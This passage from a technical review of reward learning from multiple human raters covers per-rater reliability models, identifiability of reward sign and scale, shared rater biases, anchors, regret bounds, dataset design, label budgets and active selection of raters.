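The proof relies on σ being strictly increasing, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one value of β_k·Δr. Suppose rater A picks X over Y 88% of the time and rater B does so 73% of the time. Then β_A·Δr is about 2 and β_B·Δr is about 1, so β_A is about twice β_B, whatever Δr is. If chains of shared pairs link all the raters, the same calculation gives the ratios between all of them. Once the ratios are known, every rater's choices give reward gaps in the same unit, and adding up the gaps along a chain of compared outputs gives the reward difference between any two of them.

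Without such connections, there are more ambiguities. If A judges only medical answers and B only legal ones, the model fits the data equally well when B's β is halved and all reward gaps between legal answers are doubled, or when both are negated. The legal part of the reward could then have the wrong sign while the medical part is right. Sharing pairs is sufficient to connect raters, but not necessary. If A has compared X with Y and Y with Z, A's choices also determine the gap between X and Z, so B can be connected to A by judging X against Z.

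In the experiments where Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots, each rater labelled a private set of pairs, so the theorem does not cover them, as they acknowledge. The reward network connected the raters, because learning from one rater's labels also changes the scores of outputs that only another rater has judged. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as an effect of training, not as proof that the parameters are identifiable. How well it works probably depends on how flexible the reward is. In their tests without a robot, the whole reward had 16 parameters, so one rater's labels constrained the scores of everyone's outputs. A network with millions of parameters could more easily learn separate scales for separate topics. Liu and colleagues still ask under what conditions sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons identify what developers want to learn.

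### Which sign training finds

Since the two signs fit equally well, the training process determines which one is learned. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial outputs with a known reward. They divided the outputs among four simulated raters, each of whom labelled 256 pairs from their own share. They repeated training with 200 random seeds and counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one.

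| Raters | Correct when every reward starts at zero | Correct with a large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the reward starts at zero, the larger group of raters sets its direction, and all raters are then judged against it. If the reward starts at large random values, it has an arbitrary direction before any label has had an effect, and raters who happen to agree with that direction gain trust. Starting this way usually ruined training when most raters were reliable, but sometimes rescued it when most raters gave reversed labels.

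The starting values don't have to be exactly zero. Hosseini and colleagues found that at least 92% of runs were correct in every mixture they tried with a reliable majority, as long as the typical reward gap at the start was no more than 0.5, which is roughly what an ordinary network produces. At 1.4, the value used in the last column of the table, far fewer runs were correct.

Another experiment covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a team of ten. When training started from zero, about 99% of runs were correct on average if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Results were close to chance when the two groups were equal in number, and training learned the wrong sign when there were more reversed raters. Random raters favoured neither side, although having many of them made the results less clear when the other two groups were nearly equal. A team can therefore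 succeed even if most of its members guess, provided the rest are mostly reliable.

Every rater in these tests gave the same number of labels. An ordinary pooled fit weights each label equally, so one reversed rater with 1,000 labels can outweigh three reliable raters with 100 each. When workloads are uneven, developers would need to check that reliable raters are the majority and also gave most of the labels, or sample equally from each rater at the start.

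Shejole and colleagues tested models on real judgments of age from photographs, adding simulated workers who guessed, always chose one side, or reversed their answers. Models with a parameter for each worker held up best as the share of simulated workers rose to 44.4%. The original workers were always in the majority, so the result is consistent with the condition but does not show what happens when it fails.

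When there are as many adversaries as honest workers, the adversaries can prevent any algorithm from telling the two groups apart better than chance. Jagabathula and colleagues prove this for the case where honest workers are always right and the adversaries know their answers. The adversaries can answer as honest workers would if the truth about some tasks were the opposite. Anyone who sees only the labels then finds two groups of equal size that contradict each other, and has no reason to prefer either.

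Even a majority of honest workers can be too small. Jagabathula and colleagues also study adversaries who answer "yes" to everything. When "yes" is the right answer more often, these adversaries are right more often, so the algorithm needs a larger honest majority to give honest workers the better scores.

### Estimating raters when the reward is right

Cao and colleagues' theorem on recovering each rater's true q_k avoids the question of sign because it assumes a perfectly calibrated model, one whose preference probabilities are already correct. It also requires unlimited labels and, for each rater, some labelled pairs whose true preference probability isn't 50%. Under these assumptions, the updates recover the true q_k from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1.

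The proof is short because the premise leaves only one unknown per rater, q_k. With the reward held fixed, the average log-probability of rater k's labels is strictly concave in q_k, so it has a single peak. That peak is at the true q_k, and the updates converge to it. Even for a reversed rater, an estimate that starts at q = 0.9 would end near zero.

An error in the reward shifts the estimate of q_k. Suppose every pair has a true reward gap of 2 and a rater has q_k = 0.9, so the rater picks the better answer 80.5% of the time. The updates settle on the value of q_k that reproduces this percentage, given the gap that the model assumes.

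| Gap the model assumes | Estimate of q_k (true value 0.90) |
|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.90 |
| 4 (too confident) | 0.82 |
| 1 (too cautious) | 1.00 |
| −2 (reversed) | 0.10 |

An overconfident model treats close calls as easy, so it attributes disagreement on them to rater error. An underconfident model makes the rater look perfect. A model whose preferences are reversed also exactly reverses the estimate of the rater.

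For their noise test, Cao and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which was only approximately calibrated. They treated labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the truth and added random errors to comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The estimates of q_k still followed the true values closely.

This is good evidence that the method tolerates imperfect calibration when errors are random. But the added errors were unrelated to the content of the answers or to other raters' errors, so the test could not reveal a bias that raters share. There is no such check on real data. When Cao and colleagues applied the method to the 227 raters in MultiPref, most estimates were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones. The tail appeared with both language models they used and with starting values from 0.80 to 0.99, so it reflects something in the labels. We cannot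 tell from the estimates alone whether the raters with low estimates are careless or disagree with the others.

### Raters who change

Giving each rater a single β_k or q_k assumes that the rater's behaviour stays the same across tasks. Jagabathula and colleagues describe workers who break this assumption, such as those who label the first few tasks accurately and then answer at random, or who always answer "yes" to some kinds of task and "no" to others.

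Suppose a rater compares 250 pairs with a gap of 2, takes care over the first 50, and guesses the rest. The rater is right 88% of the time at first, 50% of the time later, and about 58% of the time overall. A single reliability estimate based on all 250 labels gives the 50 careful labels too little weight and the 200 guesses too much. A screening test at the start would make things worse, because the rater would pass it and be treated as careful throughout. Developers can catch this pattern by spreading test questions throughout the job, or by estimating reliability separately for early and late labels, though the second method leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

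Jagabathula and colleagues instead look for unusual workers without assuming any particular error pattern. On each task with both "yes" and "no" answers, their simpler algorithm divides one penalty point equally among the workers who said "yes" and another among those who said "no". If one worker disagrees with nine others, the lone dissenter receives a whole point and the others receive a ninth each. On five real datasets, removing up to ten of the workers with the highest penalties under this algorithm or a second one improved the accuracy of standard methods for combining labels by 9.8% on average. Some of those methods already estimated each worker's accuracy, so the gain suggests that the removed workers did not behave as the standard models assume. But penalizing dissent also penalizes workers who are right when most others are wrong.

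### Mistakes that raters share

Methods that compare raters with each other treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. This is sound only if raters have no other reason to agree. Suppose raters A and B both copy their answers from the same website, whose answers are no better than random, while C works alone and is right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C half the time. The covariance is 1 for A and B and 0 for the other two pairs. The formula (2q_j − 1)(2q_k − 1) fits these values only if A and B are perfect and C guesses. EM that starts from the majority vote gives the same result.

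Adding careful raters may not be enough to outweigh raters who copy. In a team with two copying raters and five independent ones who are each right 70% of the time, the copying pair has a covariance of 1, while any two independent raters have a covariance of 0.16. Chhan and colleagues would take the weights from the leading eigenvector, which in this case gives all the weight to the copying pair.

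With four or more raters, developers can partly check whether the raters' errors are independent. If they are, the covariance of A and B times that of C and D must equal the covariance of A and C times that of B and D, because both products contain each rater's 2q − 1 exactly once. Suppose A and B always give the same answer, unrelated to the truth, while C and D are independently right 90% of the time. The first product is then 0.64 and the second is 0, so developers can tell that the errors are not independent, but not which pair to believe.

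Joint estimation partly protects against copied guesses, because a reward that has to score many different answers can't easily predict random guesses. It doesn't protect against shared mistakes that follow a pattern in the answers, because the reward can learn that pattern.

Suppose the developers want accurate answers, but four of five raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of accuracy. The fifth chooses the more accurate answer 90% of the time. In half the pairs, the longer answer is also the more accurate one. The four agree with each other far more often than chance, and a reward for length predicts their choices well. The fifth rater agrees with that reward in 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is more accurate and in 10% of the others, or 50% overall. The estimates are therefore q = 0.9 for each of the four and q = 0.5 for the fifth, so the only rater who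 judged accuracy has no influence.

The mistaken estimates also produce very high confidence. When all four raters choose the longer answer, the log-odds rule puts the odds that they are right at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If length and accuracy conflicted in 80% of pairs instead of half, the fifth rater would agree with the length reward only 26% of the time. The method would then classify this rater as reversed and count each of this rater's votes for an accurate answer as a vote against it. The covariance check does not detect the error in either case, because a team with four good raters and one bad one would produce exactly the same pattern.

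### Why behaviour cannot separate bias from preference

The five raters' labels have two explanations. Either the shared reward is accuracy and four raters are biased towards length, or the shared reward is length and one rater is unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem also arises with a single person and with behaviour other than comparisons. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward could produce that behaviour if combined with the right planner.

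Three explanations fit whatever a person does. The person may be perfectly rational and want what they choose, may be perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, or may want nothing and merely act that way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observation cannot show which explanation is right.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, cannot determine the sign of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The three explanations above are among the shortest, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each of many biases affects each choice. Negating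 both the reward and the planner in any realistic account also gives another account of about the same length with the opposite reward.

The result about negation holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by arguments about how complex and variable human judgments of rationality are. The analysis also covers one person who acts deterministically, whereas the scaled model describes several people who choose with some randomness. But σ(β_k·Δr) is itself an assumption about the planner, which reduces all of a rater's biases to one number, β_k. It rules out most of the strange explanations but leaves the negated one, which the assumption of a reliable majority then rules out.

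Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot establish. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally. People must therefore share some assumptions of this kind, and developers could try to write them down.

### Outside information

Including gold items in the data is one way to make such an assumption. If the remaining ambiguity is r′ = a·r + b, one pair whose better answer is known fixes the sign of a, and two answers with known, different scores fix both a and b. The number of gold items needed to measure each rater is a separate question and depends on how noisy the labels are.

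Gold items expose a shared bias only if the bias would lead to the wrong answer. In the team of five, all the raters would score 90% on gold pairs whose more accurate answer is also the longer one. On pairs whose more accurate answer is shorter, the fifth rater would still score 90%, but the other four would score 10%. Developers therefore have to suspect the bias before they can choose gold items that test for it.

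A trusted rater, such as a member of the research team, can help in a similar way. Setting this person's β_k to 1 fixes the scale and, if enough comparisons connect the raters, the sign. It does not correct a bias that the other raters share. If the fifth rater is the trusted one, a reward for length still fits the labels as a whole better than a reward for accuracy, because the other four raters supplied 80% of them. To correct the bias, developers would also have to add a length term d_k·ΔL for each rater. The model could then fit the four raters' labels with a large d_k and a β_k near zero, and estimate the reward for accuracy from the fifth rater's labels. The labels alone would still not determine how much of the preference for length to attribute to the reward, but setting the trusted rater's d_k to zero would.

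Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove how little outside information can be enough in a related model. They give each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, which represents how much people disagree about it. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to all means. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine either.

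Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. For some answers, labels record whether the quality exceeds each threshold, which amounts to calling the answer bad, normal or good. An answer exceeds threshold τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two observed probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

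Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16%. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, with the solution s = 1 and r = 1. With finite data, the error depends on the smaller of the two sets, comparisons or anchor labels, so having more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. After training on MultiPref, reward models with anchors picked the better answer in 78% to 82% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73% for the same kind of model without them. Some of this gain may come from the extra information about quality in the anchor labels rather than from fixing the scale. On a second benchmark, the version with anchors from one of the language models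 scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

This model assigns a spread to each answer, not to each rater, so the theorem does not identify any β_k. However, both models have the same scale ambiguity, and scores from outside the comparisons would resolve it in either one. Anchors also carry over the biases of whoever supplies them. If the judge that separates good answers from normal ones prefers long answers, the anchored reward will be biased towards them too.

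### What remains when bias cannot be removed

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much the raters' bias must worsen the system's performance. In each of T rounds, M raters compare the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each rater's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from an ideal rater's, but for each rater these differences add up to at most ω over all rounds. Regret is the total amount by which the system falls short of the best policy, measured by the probability that the ideal rater would prefer each one's behaviour to the reference policy's.

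Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a regret of at most

√(T/M) + ω

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The first comes from random errors, which average out as the team grows, because Shi and colleagues assume that the raters' labels are independent once the pair is given. The second comes from bias, and hiring more raters does not reduce it. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 10, four raters give 50 + 10 and 100 raters give 10 + 10. Beyond that, additional raters bring little benefit.

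A small persistent bias is enough to make the second term dominate. If every rater's probability is off by 5 percentage points in each of the 10,000 rounds, ω is 500. In the worst case, the system loses about 5 percentage points per round, regardless of the team's size.

Ignoring bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard algorithm that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased has regret of about ω√T, capped at T. With ω = 10 that is 1,000, compared with 60 for their own algorithm with four raters. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still uncertain, which keeps early bias from causing repeated errors.

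This method does not estimate which raters are biased, and the limit ω applies to every rater. A single reversed rater makes the guarantee almost worthless. On pairs with a reward gap of 2, this rater chooses the better option with probability 12%, compared with 88% for the ideal rater, so ω reaches 7,600 in 10,000 rounds. A model that allows β_k to be negative could learn from the same rater if most raters are reliable.

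## What data does a per-rater model need?

Every label needs a persistent rater identifier, because a developer can't reverse a rater's answers without knowing which ones came from that rater. A pseudonym is enough if it stays with the same person across sessions. The model also needs enough labels from each rater, and either pairs labelled by several raters or a shared reward network to link the raters. Public datasets often lack at least one of these.

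### What real datasets record

Among public comparison datasets, MultiPref comes close to the ideal. It contains 10,461 comparisons and includes identifiers for its 227 raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. That makes 41,844 labels, or an average of 184 per rater.

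Careless sampling can destroy this structure. *ResponseRank*, which trains reward models to learn how strong each preference is, keeps one random label per pair to imitate ordinary RLHF data. Removing long texts and a test set leaves about 7,800 labels, or 35 per rater. A random tenth of those would leave three or four per rater. The paper therefore samples whole raters, adding all of one rater's comparisons before starting on the next, so a tenth of the data comes from about 23 raters with about 35 labels each. About a quarter of the labels are ties, which the training ignores, so the usable number is lower.

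HelpSteer2's disagreement data has 11,824 pairs with several labels each but no rater identities. RGPO, the method from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, needs a confusion matrix for each rater, so it uses a label's position in place of the rater's identity. It treats the first label on every pair as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on, for six raters in all. But the labels in one position can come from different people. If half the labels in every position came from people who are right 90% of the time and half from people who are right 60% of the time, every position would have an accuracy of 75% and RGPO would weight all votes equally.

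The positions' estimated reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and the paper concludes that they capture real differences in how people annotate. But the differences could also come from the pairs being labelled. The number of raters varies between pairs (from three to five, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024)), so the later positions have labels on only some pairs. The first three positions have similar scoring patterns and the last three differ from them, as one would expect if the positions separate kinds of pairs rather than kinds of people. The paper acknowledges that using positions as stand-ins for raters may add noise to the estimates.

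Some publishers remove disagreement between raters before releasing a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the sample if even those differed widely. This gives cleaner labels for pooling but removes the evidence that a per-rater model needs. If five raters only chose between two answers, at least three would always agree, and keeping just those three would make every rater look perfect. Some disagreement survives in HelpSteer3 because its raters also grade how strong their preference is. The loss could still be large, since *Diverging Preferences* found that raters favoured different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after excluding pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

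Datasets of ratings vary even more in design. In PRISM, people rated answers to their own prompts, so two raters rarely rated the same item. *PluriHarms* (2026), by contrast, collected 100 ratings for each of 150 prompts. In DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations.

| Dataset | Form | Identified raters | Labels per item | Labels per rater |
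|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Comparisons | 227 | 4 | 184 on average |
| HelpSteer2 disagreement data | Comparisons | None | 3 to 5 | Unknown |
| PRISM | Ratings | About 1,400 | Usually 1 | Varies, at least 6 for most |
| PluriHarms | Ratings | 100 | 100 | Up to 150 |
| DICES | Ratings | 123 | 123 | 350 |

In PRISM, developers can compare raters only through a reward model. PluriHarms and DICES let them compare any two raters directly, but the few hundred items in these datasets are probably too few to train a general reward model.

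### How many labels each rater must give

Suppose developers know the right answers and want to estimate q, the probability that a rater is correct, when its true value is 0.7. If they use the share of right answers among n labels, the estimate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.14 for 10 labels and 0.05 for 100. An error in the estimate also changes the weight given to the rater's votes, log(q/(1 − q)), which should be 0.85 for this rater.

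| Labels from the rater | Standard error of q | Vote weight if q is one standard error too low | Vote weight if q is one standard error too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.69 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

If a rater is right 70% of the time and has given only ten labels, ordinary luck can change their influence almost eightfold. There is a 5% chance that they get four or fewer right and appear to be wrong more often than not, and a 3% chance that they get all ten right, which would give their votes infinite weight. To separate a rater who is 70% accurate from one who is 80% accurate by two standard errors, developers need about 150 labels from each.

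Real projects need more than this, because the right answers are uncertain. In the correctness model, pairs with similar rewards also provide little information about q. If developers know the reward, they need 1.9 times as many labels for the same precision when every pair has a reward gap of 2, and 5.4 times as many when every gap is 1.

In RGPO's results on MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.646 and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a long tail scored below 0.4, close to the one third expected from guessing. Most of these low-scoring raters had labelled very few samples. Their scores are especially sensitive to individual labels because the score gives equal weight to wins for A, ties and wins for B. If a rater has judged ten pairs and three are true ties, those three labels determine a third of the score. A developer should therefore check how many labels a low-scoring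 rater has given before dismissing that rater.

### Priors and virtual comparisons

EM can make matters worse for a rater with few labels if the update of q_k includes no prior, as in the method of Cao and colleagues. Suppose a rater has given one label, and the reward gives the reported order a probability of 40%. With the reward held fixed, each round of EM multiplies the odds of q_k by 0.4/0.6. Starting from q_k = 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 6, then to 4, and drop below 1 in the sixth round. Eventually q_k approaches zero, so one mild disagreement on a close comparison leads the model to treat the rater as reversing almost every label.

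The practical version moves q_k a tenth of the way toward each small batch's estimate. This happens to avoid the problem, because a rater with few labels stays close to the starting value. But the estimate never settles, and even for a rater with thousands of labels it stays about as noisy as a plain average over 19 batches.

An explicit prior, like the one Aczel and colleagues use, solves both problems. With seven right and three wrong imaginary labels, for example, the estimate becomes

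q_k = (7 + expected number of right labels) / (10 + number of labels)

Adding ten imaginary labels, seven of them correct, to each rater's record expresses a belief that raters' accuracies centre on 70% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A rater who gets all ten real labels right then has an estimated accuracy of 0.85, so their votes have a weight of 1.73 instead of an infinite one. The imaginary labels only slightly delay the detection of reversed raters, since the estimate for a rater who is always wrong falls below ½ after five real labels.

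Crowd-BT has a different safeguard, which Bugakova and colleagues also use. It adds an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect rater, who compares that item twice with every real item, with each of the two winning once. Suppose a real item's only other comparison is a win against an item with the same score as the imaginary one. Without the imaginary comparisons, the winner's score would grow without limit. If they count as much as real ones, the winner has two wins and one loss against that score, which puts it 0.69 points ahead. With ten real wins instead of one, it would be 2.40 points ahead.

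Virtual comparisons stabilize the items' scores but contain no information about any real rater. The estimated reliability of a rater with a single label would still drift to 0 or 1, so a sparse dataset also needs a prior on reliability. The imaginary item connects groups of items that nobody has compared with each other, but only by pulling all groups towards the same score. These virtual comparisons provide no evidence about whether one group is better than another.

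### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, the number of labels per rater depends on the size of the team, not on how many people judge each pair. If 40 raters supply 10,000 labels, each gives 250, whether every pair gets one label or five. Measuring each rater more precisely therefore requires a smaller team. The standard error for each rater would be 0.014 with ten raters giving 1,000 labels each, and 0.14 with 1,000 raters giving ten each.

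But with a small team, the reward depends on a few people's habits. Suppose raters' bias towards longer answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 reward point. If nobody corrects for it, the average bias in a team of ten will typically differ from the wider population's by 0.32 points, compared with 0.03 in a team of 1,000.

The other choice is how to spread labels across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few labels on an item predict the rest of a panel's votes, using three datasets of emotion labels. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.221. On the other two, the second vote also reduced the error by only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over items did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings,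 and significantly better in 14. The paper presents this as a finding about these datasets, not as a rule for every project.

Overlap is also useful to per-rater models because it lets developers check raters against each other. A colleague's label is less reliable than a gold item, so these checks require more labels. To measure a rater who is right 70% of the time against one colleague known to be right 80% of the time, developers need 3.1 times as many labels as with gold items. Against the majority of three such colleagues, they need 1.7 times as many. If a reward model can already predict most choices, developers can check raters against its predictions too, and they lose less by spreading labels over new pairs. One reasonable compromise is to give most pairs a single label and have several raters judge a smaller shared set.

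Overlap also has to connect different groups of raters. In a dataset of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. If each person rates only one batch, raters share many comments with others in their group but none with raters outside it. Moving raters between batches would connect the groups without adding any labels.

Researchers usually collect three to five labels per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, question this practice for tests that compare AI models. They resampled human ratings to simulate two models, one that reproduced the ratings of the human pool and one with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart.

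One version of the simulation drew raters separately for each item, as if their habits didn't carry over between items. Another drew whole raters and kept each rater's ratings together across items. On DICES, the second version raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for a metric that compares the full spread of ratings. On the toxicity data, keeping the raters of each batch together raised it from 9 to 20 and increased the total number of ratings needed from 500 to 1,000. A rater's habits recur on every item, so adding items doesn't average them out.

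The result depends heavily on the metric. When the toxicity test used only the most common label, one rater per item was best in both versions. The larger figures are also rough, because 100 was the highest number tested and the simulation drew repeatedly from a limited pool of raters. None of these tests trained a reward model, so for that purpose they suggest at most that more raters per item are worthwhile when developers want to learn how opinions are spread, and more items when they want only the most common answer.

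### Gold items

Twenty gold items are enough to screen out guessers. If raters need 15 correct answers to pass, a rater who guesses between two answers passes 2% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time fails 1% of the time. The test is much less informative about raters in between, since one who is right 70% of the time passes 42% of the time. Measuring that rater's accuracy with a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 gold items, about a third of the workload if each rater gives 250 labels. For a team of 40, even twenty gold items each use up 800 of the 10,000 labels, and those 800 give the reward model almost no new information.

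Gold items can also help to score other items. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives videos numerical scores for emotion, such as how pleasant a feeling is. Fifteen volunteers first rated 400 videos directly, and the 383 with high consensus became anchors with fixed scores. Raters then made 35,639 comparisons to place 2,141 other videos on the same scale. Half of the comparisons were meant to resolve uncertain scores, 30% compared a video with an anchor, and 20% linked videos at different levels of the scale.

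The model gives each rater a probability of judging properly and assumes they otherwise choose at random between a win, a loss and a tie. Each new video starts with a rough score derived from AI-generated descriptions of its emotions. This score acts as a prior whose influence fades as comparisons accumulate. The whole procedure cost about 60% as much as conventional ratings. To check the method, Gao and colleagues let the anchors' scores vary, and the comparisons closely reproduced the original ratings.

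Anchors did not help on their own, however. In a test with five AI models as the raters, the correlation with human scores for one emotional dimension was 0.73 without anchor comparisons or bridges. Adding anchor comparisons alone lowered it to 0.68, adding bridges alone raised it to 0.75, and adding both raised it to 0.76. Each run stopped once its average uncertainty was low enough, so the anchor-only run may have stopped too early. The test covered only one dimension and used no human raters, but it is a reason not to let comparisons with gold items replace those that link ordinary items.

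### Asking the same rater twice

Checking a rater with repeated questions doesn't require an answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and always with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At those rates, each rater must judge about 190 to 400 items, which is more than the average rater in MultiPref judged.

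Developers learn less from a repeat than from a gold item. A rater who is right 70% of the time on easy pairs gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Developers would need about 156 repeats to separate this rater from a guesser by two standard errors, but only 25 gold items. A rater who is right 30% of the time also repeats 58% of their answers, so repeats can't distinguish a reliable rater from one who is usually wrong. Repeats are most useful for finding people who answer almost at random, whose labels no model can use.

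People contradict themselves often enough that it is worth having them judge some pairs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. The chatbot had used personal information about the participant for only one answer in each pair. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). If we ignore ties, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate.

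A repeat rate of 68% could come from close calls alone, so it doesn't show that the raters were careless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with β = 1 repeats a choice 61% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 79% when it is 2 and 96% when it is 4. The participants did repeat 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", although with so few judgments the difference could be chance. A developer who scores raters by their repeats should compare each result with the rate predicted from the reward gap, or raters who happen to receive difficult pairs will look unreliable.

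Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for a natural boundary between consistent and inconsistent raters. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. This measure is indirect, because prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Most people varied less within a theme, and the scores formed a continuum without separate groups of good and bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in scores, so a developer could not have used a questionnaire to predict who would be inconsistent. If reliability is a matter of degree, any cut-off for excluding raters is partly arbitrary, and a continuous parameter such as q_k or β_k describes the raters better.

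## Which rater should be asked next?

In active learning, developers choose each question and the rater who answers it based on the answers so far, instead of allocating the whole labelling budget in advance. This saves money if answers differ enough in how much they reveal.

### What an answer is worth

One way to value an answer is by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measure this with a standard quantity, the expected information gain. For each answer a person might give, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compute how far it would move the current belief about the reward, then average the results, weighting each answer by its probability.

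Another way to choose a rater is to estimate how much their advice would improve the system's decisions. Suppose the system can choose between an option worth 5 and one that is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. Without advice, both are worth 5 on average. With advice from a rater who is always right, the system gets 8 half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 6.5. With a rater who is right 88% of the time, the average is 6.14, and with one who guesses at random, it stays at 5.

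The two measures can give different results. If the uncertain option were worth either 8 or 6, the system should choose it either way, so learning the correct value would reduce uncertainty without improving this decision. In RLHF, however, the size of a reward gap matters because it determines how strongly training favours the better answer.

Raters also differ in price, so developers can divide an answer's value by its cost. In the first example, the perfect rater adds 1.5 and the other adds 1.14, so if the perfect rater costs twice as much, the other gives more value per dollar. But *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of annotation methods, notes that choosing the best ratio at each step is not generally the best plan over several steps. For example, a developer with $5 who follows this rule would choose a $1 question worth 2 units over a $5 question worth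 8, and could then no longer afford the second question.

### When a less rational rater reveals more

In the scaled model, a rater picks the better answer with probability p = σ(βΔr). The information that one comparison gives about the gap Δr is

β²·p(1−p)

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. p changes with the gap at a rate of β·p(1−p), and the information is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the answer, p(1−p). After n comparisons, the estimated gap has an error variance of roughly 1/(n × information).

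| Gap Δr | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.00006 |

The rater with β = 3 is by far the most informative on close calls. To estimate a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, developers need about 12 comparisons from this rater and about 100 from the rater with β = 1. For a gap of 2, they need about 1,130 from the rater with β = 3 and about 240 from the rater with β = 1. The rater with β = 3 picks the better answer 99.8% of the time at a gap of 2 and almost the same at a gap of 4, so developers can barely tell the two gaps apart from this rater's choices. The rater with β = 1 is right 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4, so developers can estimate the gap from how often this rater makes mistakes.

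The formula reaches its maximum when β·|Δr| is about 2.4, so the most informative rater for any given pair is one who picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

A rater with a lower β can be more informative about the size of the gap between two answers, but not about its direction. Suppose developers know that one answer is better by 2 but not which one. An answer from the rater with β = 3 then provides 0.98 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question, and an answer from the rater with β = 1 provides 0.47. If they know which answer is better but not whether the gap is 2 or 4, the rater with β = 3 provides 0.001 bits and the rater with β = 1 provides 0.032.

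*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* builds a selection rule on this effect. It assumes that each rater's β_k is known and that all raters share one reward, a weighted sum of an item's features. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. Given a random pair of items, it calculates which rater's answer would make this distribution most accurate on average, asks that rater, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The paper proves that the distribution converges to the true weights if the raters have positive, finite β.

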